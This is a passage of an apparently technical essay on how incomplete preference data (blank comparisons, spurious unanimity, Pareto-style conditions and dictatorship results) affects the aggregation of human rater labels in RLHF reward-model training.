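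Eisermann's hierarchies reverse this. The raters at the top pass a decision down to the next group if they find a at least as good as b, so a tie lets the others decide. A blank does not, because a rater who leaves the pair blank hasn't found a at least as good as b. *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002) proves that a general form of this priority order is the only way to combine preference relations that meets conditions similar to Arrow's. A developer who ignores blanks is therefore letting them pass decisions down, which this kind of rule does not allow.

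A developer who needs only one good response might look for one that no rater ranks below another. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2022) distinguishes this from a response that a rater ranks above all others. The two conditions are the same for a rater with a complete ordering and no ties, but they can differ when the rater leaves comparisons blank. In the three-label example, no response meets even the first, weaker condition, because each has one rater who ranks it below another. A fourth response that no rater compared with anything would meet it automatically.

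### How blanks create agreement

Cycles are at least visible in the data. A developer may not notice that blanks also make people appear to agree when they don't.

Suppose 60% of a large population prefers a to b and 40% prefers b to a. A developer draws five people at random. If all five answer, they agree on a with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, and on b with probability 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. So they agree 8.8% of the time, and about 12% of these agreements favour the minority view.

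Now suppose each person answers with probability 0.4, whatever they prefer. The respondents seem to agree on a if nobody answers b, except when nobody answers at all. With n raters, a share p who prefer a, and a probability r of answering, this gives

P(agreement on a) = (1 − (1 − p)r)ⁿ − (1 − r)ⁿ

P(agreement on b) = (1 − pr)ⁿ − (1 − r)ⁿ.

In the example, the respondents agree on the majority view with probability 0.84⁵ − 0.6⁵, or 34.0%, and on the minority view with probability 0.76⁵ − 0.6⁵, or 17.6%. In 7.8% of cases, nobody answers. When at least one person answers, the respondents therefore agree 56% of the time, and 34% of these agreements favour the minority view. People's preferences are the same as before, but blanks have made agreement more than six times as common and much less reliable.

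The number of respondents explains most of the change:

| Respondents out of five | How often this happens | Chance that they agree | Agreements that favour the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | – | – |
| 1 | 25.9% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 52% | 31% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 28% | 23% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.8% | 12% |

When only one person answers, that answer counts as unanimous, and such cases make up half of all the agreements. In a dataset with one label per pair, every labeled pair is therefore unanimous, and 40% of them would favour the minority view.

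Hiring more raters doesn't help if the number of answers per pair stays the same. Fifty people who each answer with probability 0.04 give two answers on average, just as five people do with probability 0.4. When anyone answers, the respondents still all agree 56% of the time, and in 35% of those agreements they hold the minority view.

The effect is smaller when people mostly agree, but blanks still make a large difference. Suppose 84% of people prefer a, the share that InstructGPT's agreement rate implies if every pair has the same split. If all five raters answer, they all agree 42% of the time, and about one in 4,000 of those agreements favours the minority view. If each rater answers with probability 0.4, those who answer all agree in 75% of the cases where anyone answers, and about one in 13 of those agreements favours the minority view.

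### When silence depends on opinion

So far we have assumed that the blanks are random, so that respondents still represent the population on average. This is reasonable if the developer assigns pairs at random and raters answer every pair they see. It may fail when raters can skip pairs. For example, people who object strongly to one response may be more likely to answer than people with a slight preference.

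The developer can produce the same pattern afterwards by dropping weak preferences, as Anthropic's researchers did. If most people slightly prefer a and a few strongly prefer b, this leaves only the minority's labels.

Let s be the probability that someone who prefers a answers, and t the probability that someone who prefers b does. The same reasoning as before gives

P(agreement on a) = (1 − (1 − p)t)ⁿ − (1 − ps − (1 − p)t)ⁿ

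P(agreement on b) = (1 − ps)ⁿ − (1 − ps − (1 − p)t)ⁿ.

In this example, the 60/40 split and the five raters stay the same, but the majority answers with probability 0.2 and the minority with probability 0.8. The probability of agreement on b, the minority view, is 0.88⁵ − 0.56⁵, or 47%, and the probability of agreement on a, the majority view, is 0.68⁵ − 0.56⁵, or 9%. These are shares of all cases, including the 5.5% in which nobody answers. Of the agreements, 84% are on the minority view, compared with 34% when blanks are random, although the overall answer rate rises only from 40% to 44%.

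With a 60/40 split, most respondents will hold the minority view whenever the minority answers more than 1.5 times as often as the majority. A developer can't detect this from the labels, because a population that splits 27 to 73 in favour of b and answers 44% of the time regardless of opinion would produce almost the same data.

### What the missing answers could have been

One cautious response is to work out how far the blanks could change the result. If two of five raters choose a and three leave the pair blank, between 40% and 100% of the five prefer a, assuming that everyone has a strict preference, whether or not they reported it.

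These bounds can be calculated from the margin and turnout that Camps and colleagues record. The true share for a is at least the share of all raters who report preferring a, and at most 100% minus the share who report preferring b. The range is as wide as 100% minus the turnout. In a large sample from the example with opinion-dependent blanks, 12% of raters report preferring a, 32% report preferring b, and 56% leave the pair blank, so the true share for a is between 12% and 68%. The correct figure, 60%, is within this range, while the share among those who answered is 27%.

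The bounds are valid, but often too wide to use. Camps and colleagues note that one has to decide whether the total includes only actual voters or potential ones as well. If it includes all 227 MultiPref raters, and all four who saw a pair chose *a*, the true share preferring *a* is between 1.8% and 100%. If it includes only those four, the share is exactly 100%, but it gives no information about the other raters.

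A developer can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much more often one side answers than the other. In the example, the respondents favour b by 32 to 12. With a limit of four times as often, the true share for a is between 12% and 60%, which just includes the correct figure. With a limit of twice as often, the range is 16% to 43%, which excludes it. This method also requires labels on both sides, so it gives no useful bound when the few answers to a pair all agree, which is where blanks may have created the agreement.

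Social choice theorists apply the same idea to whole rankings. They treat a blank as a hidden part of a complete ranking and consider every way of filling it in. A possible winner wins in at least one of the completed versions, and a necessary winner wins in all of them. In the three-label example, each response could beat the other two by majority vote if the missing preferences favored it, so all three are possible winners and none is a necessary winner. This describes the evidence accurately but doesn't settle which response the developer should prefer.

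The completions have to be consistent with what each rater said. *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with one voter who prefers a to b and says nothing about c. In a knockout vote, b can't win, because a stays above b wherever this voter places c. But if a developer keeps only the majority result, a over b, then b looks like a possible winner, because c might beat a and b might then beat c. That would require the voter to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A dataset that records only vote totals for each pair can therefore make responses look like possible winners when they are not.

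Possible winners can also be hard to compute. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information*, proved that finding them is NP-complete for many common voting rules even if each voter leaves only one or two pairs open, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes NP-complete at one open pair per voter for a version of Copeland's rule, which counts an option's head-to-head wins and gives partial credit for ties, and at two for the maximin rule, which judges an option by its worst head-to-head result. But Dey and Misra also report an earlier proof that the problem is manageable when the number of options is fixed, so it is less of a concern for the handful of responses to one prompt than for a long leaderboard of models.

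Filling in a rater's blank comparison makes no sense if the blank hides no preference. Kruger and Terzopoulou describe a traveller who prefers a seaside hotel to a city hotel in summer, and the city hotel to a mountain hotel in winter. This traveller would go to the seaside only in summer and to the mountains only in winter, so comparing those two hotels has no meaning. Any way of filling in the blank would invent a preference, even ranking the seaside hotel above the mountain hotel, as transitivity seems to imply.

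### Requiring more respondents

A developer could also ignore agreement unless enough people have answered. This helps if blanks are random. In the original example, if at least two of the five must answer, the respondents agree in 39% of the eligible cases, and 28% of those agreements favour the minority view. If at least three must answer, the respondents agree in 24% of the eligible cases, and 22% of those agreements still favour the minority view, but only 32% of pairs have enough answers.

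When raters' opinions affect whether they answer, the same requirement makes the errors worse. If raters who prefer a answer with probability 0.2 and those who prefer b answer with probability 0.8, a respondent is 8/3 times as likely to choose b as a. A lone respondent favours b, the minority view, 73% of the time. Two respondents who agree favour it 88% of the time, and three who agree, 95%, so a larger unanimous group makes the mistake look more certain.

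A minimum count also doesn't prevent cycles unless it is very high. Terzopoulou's results imply that a rule that judges each pair separately can exclude three-way cycles only if every ranking it accepts has the support of more than two-thirds of all raters, including those who left the pair blank. The threshold is two-thirds because a rater with consistent labels can support at most two of the three rankings in a cycle. With n raters, the three rankings have at most 2n supporters in total, so they can't all have more than 2n/3.

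Respondent unanimity allows a lower threshold if the developer first adds the preferences that each rater's labels imply. A rater who ranks a above b and b above c then also ranks a above c, so the raters who compare a and c can't all rank c above a. Each rater can therefore support only one ranking in a three-way cycle of agreements, and requiring answers from more than a third of all raters on each pair is enough to rule out such cycles. MultiPref has 227 raters, so it would need at least 76 answers per pair, but it has four per pair. Longer cycles need higher minimums. In the example with two raters and four responses, each pair in the cycle has an answer from one rater, which is half of the total.

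A minimum count can also give people a reason to stay silent. Terzopoulou returns to the college board, which now has 100 members and a rule that at least 21 must vote on the fruit and at least half of the votes must be in favour. Twenty members want fruit and plan to vote. The president, Isabelle, doesn't want it, and the others have no opinion. If Isabelle votes against the fruit, she brings the count to 21 and it wins by 20 votes to one, but if she abstains, the vote fails. Terzopoulou cites experimental evidence that people who expect to lose a referendum with such a requirement often abstain. If the rule required voters to be unanimous, Isabelle could block the fruit by voting against it, so she would have no reason to hide her view.

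### Weighting raters by how much they answered

If every label on a pair favours a, then a has all the weight, however the developer divides it, so weights can't overturn an agreement among respondents. But they can determine which label is overridden when the agreements form a cycle, and change the result on pairs where respondents disagree.

In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study rules that weight each label by how many pairs its rater answered, then choose the complete ranking that agrees with the labels of greatest total weight. In the three-label example, all three labels weigh the same, so three rankings tie, each agreeing with two labels. If rater 1 also labeled nine pairs elsewhere and the rule gives every rater the same total weight, rater 1's label for a over b weighs only a tenth as much as each of the others. The rule then overrides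 that label and returns b, c, a.

Two reasonable principles lead to different weights. The first is a cautious form of majority rule, applied only when nobody compares a or b with anything else, so that no cycle can involve them. If more raters rank a above b than b above a, the result must rank a above b. Suppose 51 raters who each answered one pair prefer a, and 50 who each answered many pairs prefer b. The result must favor a, so a label from a prolific rater can't weigh 2% more than one from an occasional rater. With larger groups, even a smaller difference would reverse a majority. The same argument shows that a prolific rater's label can't weigh less, so all labels must have equal weight.

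The other principle is that the result should not change when raters with compatible labels make a pact to pool them. Suppose three such raters have each labeled a different pair, and they agree to each submit all three labels. Each label now appears three times, so each copy must weigh a third as much as the original. A label's weight must therefore be inversely proportional to the number of pairs its rater answered, which gives all raters the same total weight.

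Even that fails when the members of a pact answered different numbers of pairs. Suppose one rater has a single label, with weight 1, and another has two labels on different pairs, each with weight 1/2. If both submit all three labels, the total weight of the first label falls from 1 to 2/3, and that of each of the others rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Terzopoulou and Endriss proved that no weights based on the number of answers can prevent such shifts in every case.

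Giving raters equal total weight can correct for some opinion-dependent silence. Suppose raters who prefer option a label 20% of the pairs they see, whatever the subject, and raters who prefer option b label 80%. Out of ten pairs, a rater in the first group labels two on average and a rater in the second labels eight, so their labels weigh about 1/2 and 1/8 each. The weights roughly cancel the difference in response rates, and the respondents' split moves back towards 60/40. But if the first group is unusually silent only on this pair, its labels get no extra weight and the bias remains. In either case, if nobody from the majority labels a pair, the result is still unanimous for the minority's choice.

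Another limitation of counting labels is that a simple count of wins ignores the strength of the opponents and the number of comparisons, which both vary more when the data have gaps. Chebotarev and Shamis give an example in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*. One voter says that options 2 and 3 are better than option 4 and knows nothing about option 1. Another says that option 1 is better than option 3 and knows nothing about options 2 and 4. There is no disagreement and no cycle, so respondent unanimity and transitivity put option 1 above option 4, although neither voter compared them. These conditions don't determine the order of options 1 and 2, which have one win each. Chebotarev and Shamis give option 1 a small advantage because it beat option 3, which beat option 4.

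### Recording why a comparison is blank

Recording the reason for each blank when it occurs may be the most useful remedy, because different reasons call for different treatment. If a rater never saw the pair because pairs were assigned at random, the developer can leave that rater out without biasing the result, though the number of answers may still be too small. If a rater saw the pair and skipped it, the blank may depend on the rater's opinion, so the worst-case bounds are a better guide than the split among respondents. If a rater considered both responses and found them incomparable, the developer has a reason not to call the others' preference unanimous. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues that society should not ignore this kind of blank.

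Heitzig's method of collecting preferences separates some of these cases. He assumes that everyone has answered two questions about each pair: whether a is at least as desirable as b, and whether b is at least as desirable as a. One yes and one no is a strict preference, two yeses are a tie, and two noes mean the person is undecided. This doubles the number of questions, and two noes could still mean either incomparability or a lack of knowledge.

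A skipped pair doesn't reveal which option the rater would have chosen. To find out whether raters who skip a pair have different preferences from those who answer, a developer could pay a random sample of them to answer. In the 60/40 example with opinion-dependent blanks, about 86% of the people who left the pair blank prefer a, so even a small follow-up would probably show that the respondents were unrepresentative. However, raters who skipped because they had no opinion may, if pressed to answer, give the kind of unstable labels that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

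## Unanimity reached for opposed reasons

Missing answers can make raters seem to agree when they don't, but raters who all answer may still agree for opposite reasons. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. It matters for dictatorship because a pooled preference that respects every such agreement often has to take its beliefs or its values from one person. Older results of this kind concern people who can rank everything. In a recent result that allows unranked options, a condition that takes those gaps into account usually produces a dictator.

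### How opposite reasons cancel

Mongin imagines a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a neighbour that is modernising fast. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign products, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, and would welcome that. Everyone else wants the old way of life to survive and expects only a little extra traffic. Both groups prefer to have the bridge, but the second group would oppose the bridge if it came to share the first group's forecast.

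The arithmetic is simple. Suppose option a leads to outcome c if some event happens and to outcome d if it doesn't, while option b does the reverse. For someone who gives the event probability P and values the outcomes at U(c) and U(d), the expected utility of a minus that of b is

(2P − 1)(U(c) − U(d)).

For a person who thinks the event likely and prefers c, both factors are positive, so their product is positive. For a person who thinks it unlikely and prefers d, both factors are negative, so the product is still positive. Both people therefore prefer a to b, although they disagree about the likely result of a and about which outcome is better.

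Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each therefore wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths, or about 83%. Both put their own chance at 85% or more, so each expects to gain at least 0.1 from the duel. But their estimates can't both be right, and whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4.

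Mongin argues that a pooled judgement needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. The reasons have to come from the beliefs and values behind people's preferences, and in these cases those beliefs and values conflict. This conflict doesn't show that nobody should build the bridge. Likewise, Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

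Mongin treats the idea that people are entitled to what they unanimously choose as a separate principle, democratic sovereignty. It concerns what citizens decide, whereas the Pareto condition concerns what they prefer. This matters for RLHF because a contractor who labels one response as better is reporting a preference, not voting on how the chatbot should behave.

### One set of probabilities for everyone

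John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem covers people who agree on all probabilities and who each maximise expected utility. If their pooled preference also maximises expected utility and respects unanimity, then its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, and everyone can have a positive weight.

This fails when people's probabilities differ. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that if a procedure pools beliefs and values separately, then maximises expected utility, it must copy its beliefs from one person if it is to respect unanimous beliefs and always satisfy the Pareto condition. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish gave a two-person version in 1989. Mongin informally restates a general theorem from 1995, in which full unanimity leads to a pooled preference that takes either its probabilities or its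 utilities from one person. Under strong Pareto, there may be no acceptable pooled preference. Both conclusions require people's beliefs and values to be diverse enough.

The difficulty in the duel arises because an expected-utility maximiser can give each event only one probability. The gentlemen's expected utilities, each calculated with his own probabilities, add up to 0.2, so the sum respects their agreement. But if both are calculated with the same probability of the first gentleman's victory, the total under equal weights is −4, whatever that probability is. Even if the maximiser adopts the first gentleman's own estimate of 85%, it has to give him about 98% of the weight before it prefers the duel, and with different stakes even that would not be enough.

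Several economists have responded by weakening the unanimity condition. Gilboa and colleagues applied it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, and proved that this weaker condition makes both the pooled utilities and the pooled probabilities weighted combinations of the individual ones. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities would give each gentleman an even chance of winning, and the group would reject the duel. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule when it learns something. The rules that meet this requirement combine values linearly but beliefs geometrically, by multiplying people's probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects the person's weight, and rescaling the results.

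Agreement on beliefs is not always a good guide either. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which few balls are white, say one in ten, look at it privately and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is a 90% chance that the other person drew a black one, which would mean that exactly one of the two balls was white. If both people report that exactly one white ball is the most likely result, both must have drawn white. An observer who hears both reports should therefore reject the belief they share. Raters also tend to work separately, and a developer usually sees only their answers, so even sincere agreement about the facts can leave out what each rater knows.

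### People who hold several probabilities

So far each person has had one probability for each event, so they could compare any two options. In economist Truman Bewley's 1986 model, a person may instead hold a set of probability distributions that all seem plausible. The person finds f at least as good as g only if f's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. If some distributions favour f and others favour g, the person leaves the pair unranked.

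In Bewley's model, each person has only one utility function, so they can always compare two certain outcomes. They leave a pair unranked only because they are unsure of the probabilities, and a person with a single plausible probability distribution ranks every pair.

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) works out what ordinary unanimity requires of such people. In its example, the European Commission is assessing a climate policy. The French government puts the chance of warming reaching 4°C under the policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. If the Commission wants to follow every preference that both governments share while giving weight to both, it may use only the probabilities that both find plausible, which run from 40% to 50%.

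To see why, suppose the Commission also took 55% seriously. Consider a bet that affects only France, which gains one unit of utility if warming stays below 4°C and loses one otherwise. At any probability up to 50%, France doesn't expect to lose, so it finds the bet at least as good as no bet. Britain is indifferent. The Commission should therefore also find the bet at least as good as no bet, but at 55% it expects a loss of 0.1.

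The theorem behind this example is that everyone can have a positive weight only if at least one distribution is plausible to all. If the French range were 10% to 30%, it would not overlap with the British one, and the Commission would have to ignore one of the governments. The older impossibility is the special case in which everyone has a single distribution, since single distributions overlap only if they are identical. A person who is certain of one distribution also has unusual power. If Britain were sure the probability was 45%, the Commission would have to adopt 45% or give Britain no weight.

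Overlap is enough only because Bewley's model treats every plausible distribution alike. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people find some distributions more plausible than others. The pooled preference then has to give someone no weight unless everyone shares a most plausible distribution. If France's best guess were 45% and Britain's 46%, one of them would get no weight, however similar their views were otherwise. But these graded preferences may be intransitive, so it is less clear that a pooled preference should take the same form.

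### A condition that counts silence

Ordinary unanimity gives no guidance if nine people prefer a to b and a tenth can't decide. But none of the ten finds b at least as good as a, which is also a kind of agreement. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura propose a condition called Pareto* that respects it. If no rater finds b at least as good as a, the pooled ranking must not put b at least as high as a. They argue that people have some reason for withholding judgement, and that a pooled preference should take this into account.

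Pareto* is the same condition as Endriss and Grandi's groundedness, so the pooled ranking has to leave a pair unranked if everyone does. Pareto* is less demanding than respondent unanimity. In the example with ten people, respondent unanimity would require the pooled ranking to put a above b, while Pareto* also allows it to leave the pair unranked. The three single labels that form a cycle therefore create no contradiction under Pareto*, since the pooled ranking can leave all three pairs unranked.

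Kurata and Nakamura's first theorem makes two assumptions. Everyone's preferences follow Bewley's model, and so does the pooled preference. People's tastes are also linearly independent, which means that for each person there are two outcomes that this person ranks and everyone else finds equally good. Under these assumptions, Pareto* holds exactly when the pooled utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and one of two further conditions is met:

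- Everyone with a positive weight holds the same single distribution, and the pooled set of distributions includes it.
- Only one person has a positive weight, and the pooled set includes every distribution that this person finds plausible.

In the second case, one person is a dictator over tastes. The first case can avoid this, but only by ignoring the tastes of everyone who is unsure of the probabilities. If everyone is unsure, the first case can't arise, so there must be a dictator even if they all find exactly the same distributions plausible. Everyone in that group could have a positive weight under ordinary unanimity, by Danan and colleagues' theorem.

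### Ann and Bob

Kurata and Nakamura illustrate the problem with two politicians who are choosing between the status quo and a reform. The status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform's effects depend on which of two states of the world occurs:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility from the reform | 30 | −70 |
| Bob's utility from the reform | −70 | 30 |
| Average | −20 | −20 |

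Both politicians think the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8. If it is p, Ann's expected utility from the reform is 100p − 70, which ranges from −50 to 10. Bob's is 30 − 100p, which ranges from 10 to −50. For each of them, the reform is better at some probabilities in this range and worse at others, so both leave the pair unranked.

Neither politician finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, so under Pareto* the pooled preference must not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. But with equal weights, the reform is worth −20 whatever the pooled probabilities are, so the pooled preference must rank the status quo above it.

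The politicians' agreement is spurious. Ann is reluctant to call the status quo at least as good because state A might be likely, and Bob is reluctant because state B might be. They have the same set of plausible probabilities but rely on opposite ends of it. A person withholds judgement if even one plausible distribution favours the reform, so wider uncertainty makes it easier for people with opposed tastes to agree in this way.

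Giving Ann more weight doesn't solve the problem. If she has 90% of the weight and the pooled range is the same as theirs, the reform is worth 4 when p is 0.8, so this conflict disappears. But another reform might have the same effects on Ann and nine times the effect on Bob, who would get −630 in state A and 270 in state B. Both politicians would again leave the pair unranked, while the weighted average would be −36 in either state. As long as Bob's weight is positive, high enough stakes for him can recreate the conflict, so his weight has to be zero.

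A narrower range doesn't prevent this either. Suppose both politicians put the probability of state A between 0.49 and 0.51. If a reform gives each of them 100 in their own good state and −102 in the other, each can expect a gain of about 1, while their average gain is −1 in either state. Any uncertainty allows such a case if the utilities can take suitable values.

### What kind of dictator this is

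Arrow's dictator prevails under every profile, but Kurata and Nakamura's theorem concerns a single profile. If people's preferences changed, the pooled preference could follow someone else's tastes. The theorem doesn't require independence, the condition that would connect pooled rankings across profiles.

The dictator may also have less control over uncertain options than over certain ones. Since the pooled set can include distributions that the dictator considers implausible, the pooled preference may leave unranked a pair that the dictator ranks. It never reverses the dictator's strict preference, so in this one profile the person is like a weak dictator. If the pooled preference must also satisfy ordinary unanimity, the pooled set must be identical to the dictator's, and the pooled preference then matches the dictator's, including which pairs are left unranked.

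The conclusion also depends on the form of the pooled preference. The strong Pareto rule, which ranks a at least as high as b exactly when everyone does, satisfies both Pareto* and ordinary unanimity without a dictator. It would leave Ann and Bob's two options unranked, but it would also leave two certain outcomes unranked if Ann preferred one and Bob the other. Bewley's model requires a preference to rank all certain outcomes. Kurata and Nakamura therefore allow the pooled preference to be undecided about facts but not about whose interests should prevail. Someone who thinks conflicts of interest are a good reason for leaving options unranked can reject that restriction and avoid the dictator.

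### Agreement between people with the same tastes

Kurata and Nakamura keep the Bewley form and weaken Pareto* instead. Their common-taste version applies only when people have the same tastes over all the outcomes the two options could produce. Ann and Bob want opposite things from the reform, so this version does not apply to them and their conflict no longer matters.

In a second example, the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B. Ann thinks the probability of state A is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. The reform is worth pursuing only if that probability is at least 0.7, so Ann is undecided and Bob prefers the status quo. Since neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo, the common-taste condition says the pooled preference must not rank it at least as good either.

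Danan and colleagues had earlier weakened ordinary unanimity in the same way. Their version lets everyone's tastes count and requires each pooled distribution to be a weighted average of distributions that people find plausible. In the climate example, the Commission could use any probability from 10% to 60%. But in the second example with Ann and Bob, their version would allow a pooled preference for the reform based only on Ann's most optimistic estimate, 0.8.

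The common-taste version of Pareto* rules that out. It requires that if we pick any one plausible distribution from each person, the pooled set contains some weighted average of them. If we pick 0.6 from Ann and 0.3 from Bob, the pooled set must contain a probability between the two. Everyone's tastes can have a positive weight, and nobody has to be a dictator. If both common-taste conditions hold and everyone has the same set of distributions, the pooled set has to be that set.

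These conditions can be useful even if agreement about outcomes is rare. Kurata and Nakamura show that the same pooled preferences respect a wider class of agreements, those that would survive if people also adopted one another's beliefs. People can agree in this way even when their tastes differ slightly. The agreement to duel would not qualify, because a gentleman who adopted his opponent's estimate would expect to die.

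The pooled ranking cannot always be complete. In the second example, the pooled preference could rank every pair by using the single probability 0.5, which lies between 0.3 and 0.6. But if Ann and Bob both found every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, the pooled set would have to include that whole range, and some pairs would stay unranked. Whenever people share more than one distribution, the pooled set must include all the shared ones, so it cannot be a single distribution. Shared uncertainty can therefore make a complete ranking harder to achieve than confident disagreement does.

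If a complete ranking is needed, one can first pool the incomplete preferences and then fill the gaps by a separate rule, such as judging each option by its lowest expected utility. The completed ranking won't satisfy the common-taste version of Pareto*, although the pooled incomplete ranking will. Danan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any way of filling the gaps amounts to choosing how cautiously to judge each option, a choice that doesn't come from the raters.

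### People who are unsure what they want

A person may know all the relevant facts and still not know how to weigh kindness against accuracy. We can represent such a person by a set of utility functions, each with different weights on the two. The person finds one option at least as good as another only if every function in the set assigns it at least as much utility.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) studies people who each have a set of utility functions and choose between lotteries with known probabilities. It extends Harsanyi's theorem by allowing the pooled preference to have a set of utility functions too. Roughly, ordinary unanimity requires each function in the pooled set to be a weighted sum of one function from each person. But the pooled set need not include every such combination, so the pooled preference can leave far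 fewer comparisons blank than the individuals do.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) applies Pareto* to the same kind of people. Suppose there are two outcomes that every utility function of every person ranks the same way. Then Pareto* holds exactly when, for any choice of one utility function from each person, the pooled set includes a weighted sum of those chosen. Some weights can be zero, so the theorem allows copying one person but doesn't require it.

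Suppose two raters score responses for kindness and accuracy, and agree on the scores. The first thinks kindness deserves between 30% and 60% of the weight, and the second thinks between 50% and 80%. A pooled preference that gives kindness between 50% and 60% satisfies Pareto*. If both raters choose the same weight from their ranges, it must lie in the pooled range. If they choose different weights, the pooled range always contains a weight at or between them. The pooled preference leaves fewer comparisons blank than either rater does, and it matches neither rater's preference.

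Now suppose response a scores 10 for kindness and 4 for accuracy, while b scores 4 and 9. Response a is better if kindness gets more than about 45% of the weight. The first rater therefore can't decide, the second prefers a, and the pooled preference ranks a above b. The Pareto rule would leave the pair unranked because the first rater is undecided.

Uncertainty about tastes leads to a milder result than uncertainty about facts because a weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function, so the pooled preference can use it directly. Expected utility also depends on probabilities, which multiply the utilities. If Ann expects state A and Bob expects state B, the sum of their expected utilities usually doesn't equal the result of applying any one set of probabilities to the sum of their utilities. Ann gives state A a probability of 0.8 and expects 10 from the first reform, while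 Bob gives it 0.2 and also expects 10. Their expected utilities add up to 20, but if both use the same probability, the total is −40 whatever that probability is.

Pareto* can still rule out a complete ranking when people are unsure what they want, because it requires the pooled preference to leave a pair unranked if everyone does. Kurata and Nakamura also examined a weaker condition that requires only this. On its own, that condition lets the pooled preference count some of people's utility functions negatively, so it doesn't ensure that the pooled preference responds to their preferences in the right direction.

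### How far this applies to raters

Raters are most likely to disagree about both facts and values when a response gives advice with disputed effects. Suppose a user asks how to fast for three days. Response a gives detailed instructions with warnings, and response b declines to help. One rater disapproves of long fasts and expects the warnings to put most people off. Another approves of them and expects the instructions to encourage people. Both choose a. If the developer later found out what readers did, one rater would have a reason to switch to b. But the labels show only that both raters preferred a, so the developer would have to ask for their reasons to notice the problem.

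Instructions that rank the criteria, as NVIDIA's guide does, can reduce differences in values. When raters follow such a guide, their remaining disagreements are more likely to be about facts, so the common-taste conditions fit better. However, the first two raters might also disagree about whether explaining how to fast is helpful.

The assumption that tastes are linearly independent seems doubtful for a large group. Danan and colleagues point out that it requires outcomes to vary in at least as many dimensions as there are people. If raters' utilities are weighted sums of ten features of a response, at most ten raters can have linearly independent tastes, so a group of 40 contractors can't meet the condition.

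When it fails, it can be hard to say who has weight. Suppose Carol joins Ann and Bob, with the same range of probabilities and a utility that always equals the average of theirs. The first reform gives her −20 in either state, so she prefers the status quo, and Pareto* no longer prevents the pooled preference from ranking the status quo higher. The pooled preference can follow the average on every pair and still satisfy Pareto*. One could describe this as giving Ann and Bob equal weight or as copying Carol.

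Raters also probably do not maximise expected utility with a fixed set of probabilities. The person who gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three very different scores was probably not applying a stable utility function. The proof also requires options with suitable payoffs for every person in every state, and a handful of responses to a prompt may include no such options. But this is limited reassurance, because a reward model scores whatever the chatbot might write, including responses no rater has seen.

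The Bewley form describes a reward model poorly, because a reward model gives each response one number without separate probabilities and utilities. If every rater had a single set of probabilities, the score could be the sum of the raters' expected utilities, each calculated with that rater's own probabilities. In the duel, that sum is 0.2, so the score would respect the gentlemen's agreement without making either of them a dictator. But it would be endorsing a spurious agreement, which no single view of the facts would justify. The score would also violate Pareto* on any pair that all the raters had left unranked, since it ranks every pair.

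A blank label doesn't show whether a rater is unsure of the facts, as Ann is, or of their own values. Yet under the assumptions of the two theorems, Pareto* requires a dictator if all the raters are like Ann, and doesn't if they are all unsure of their values.

A developer could tell these raters apart by asking them to take the facts as given. Ann would prefer the reform if she had to assume state A, and the status quo if she had to assume state B. A rater who can't weigh kindness against accuracy would stay undecided. In the fasting example, the developer could ask which response is better if most readers are put off, and which is better if most go ahead. Some raters will be unsure of both the facts and their values, and neither theorem covers them.

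Many blanks have causes other than indecision. Danan and colleagues note that a set of utility functions may describe a person whose preferences are complete but only partly known to an observer. This description fits a rater who never saw a pair. Kurata and Nakamura's argument for Pareto* doesn't apply to such a rater, because they haven't withheld judgement. If a developer applied Pareto* to the raw labels anyway, any pair nobody had labeled would have to stay unranked, even if every rater would have chosen the same response.

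## What reward-model training does with unanimous preferences

Reward-model training violates Arrow's independence condition, so his theorem does not force it to make one rater a dictator. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and Sen's liberal paradox directly to RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) pointed out that RLHF differs from the setting of these theorems in ways that may affect what they imply.

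A reward model's ranking is complete and transitive, as the theorem requires. Whether the other conditions hold depends on which pairs raters labeled and how freely the model can assign scores.

### Scores that count wins

Suppose every rater labels every pair and the model has free scores, meaning it can give each response any score without affecting the others. When the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This is because raising a response's score slightly lowers the loss on each comparison it won, in proportion to its predicted chance of losing that comparison, and raises the loss on each comparison it lost, in proportion to its predicted chance of winning. At the minimum these effects cancel, which makes predicted and actual wins equal.

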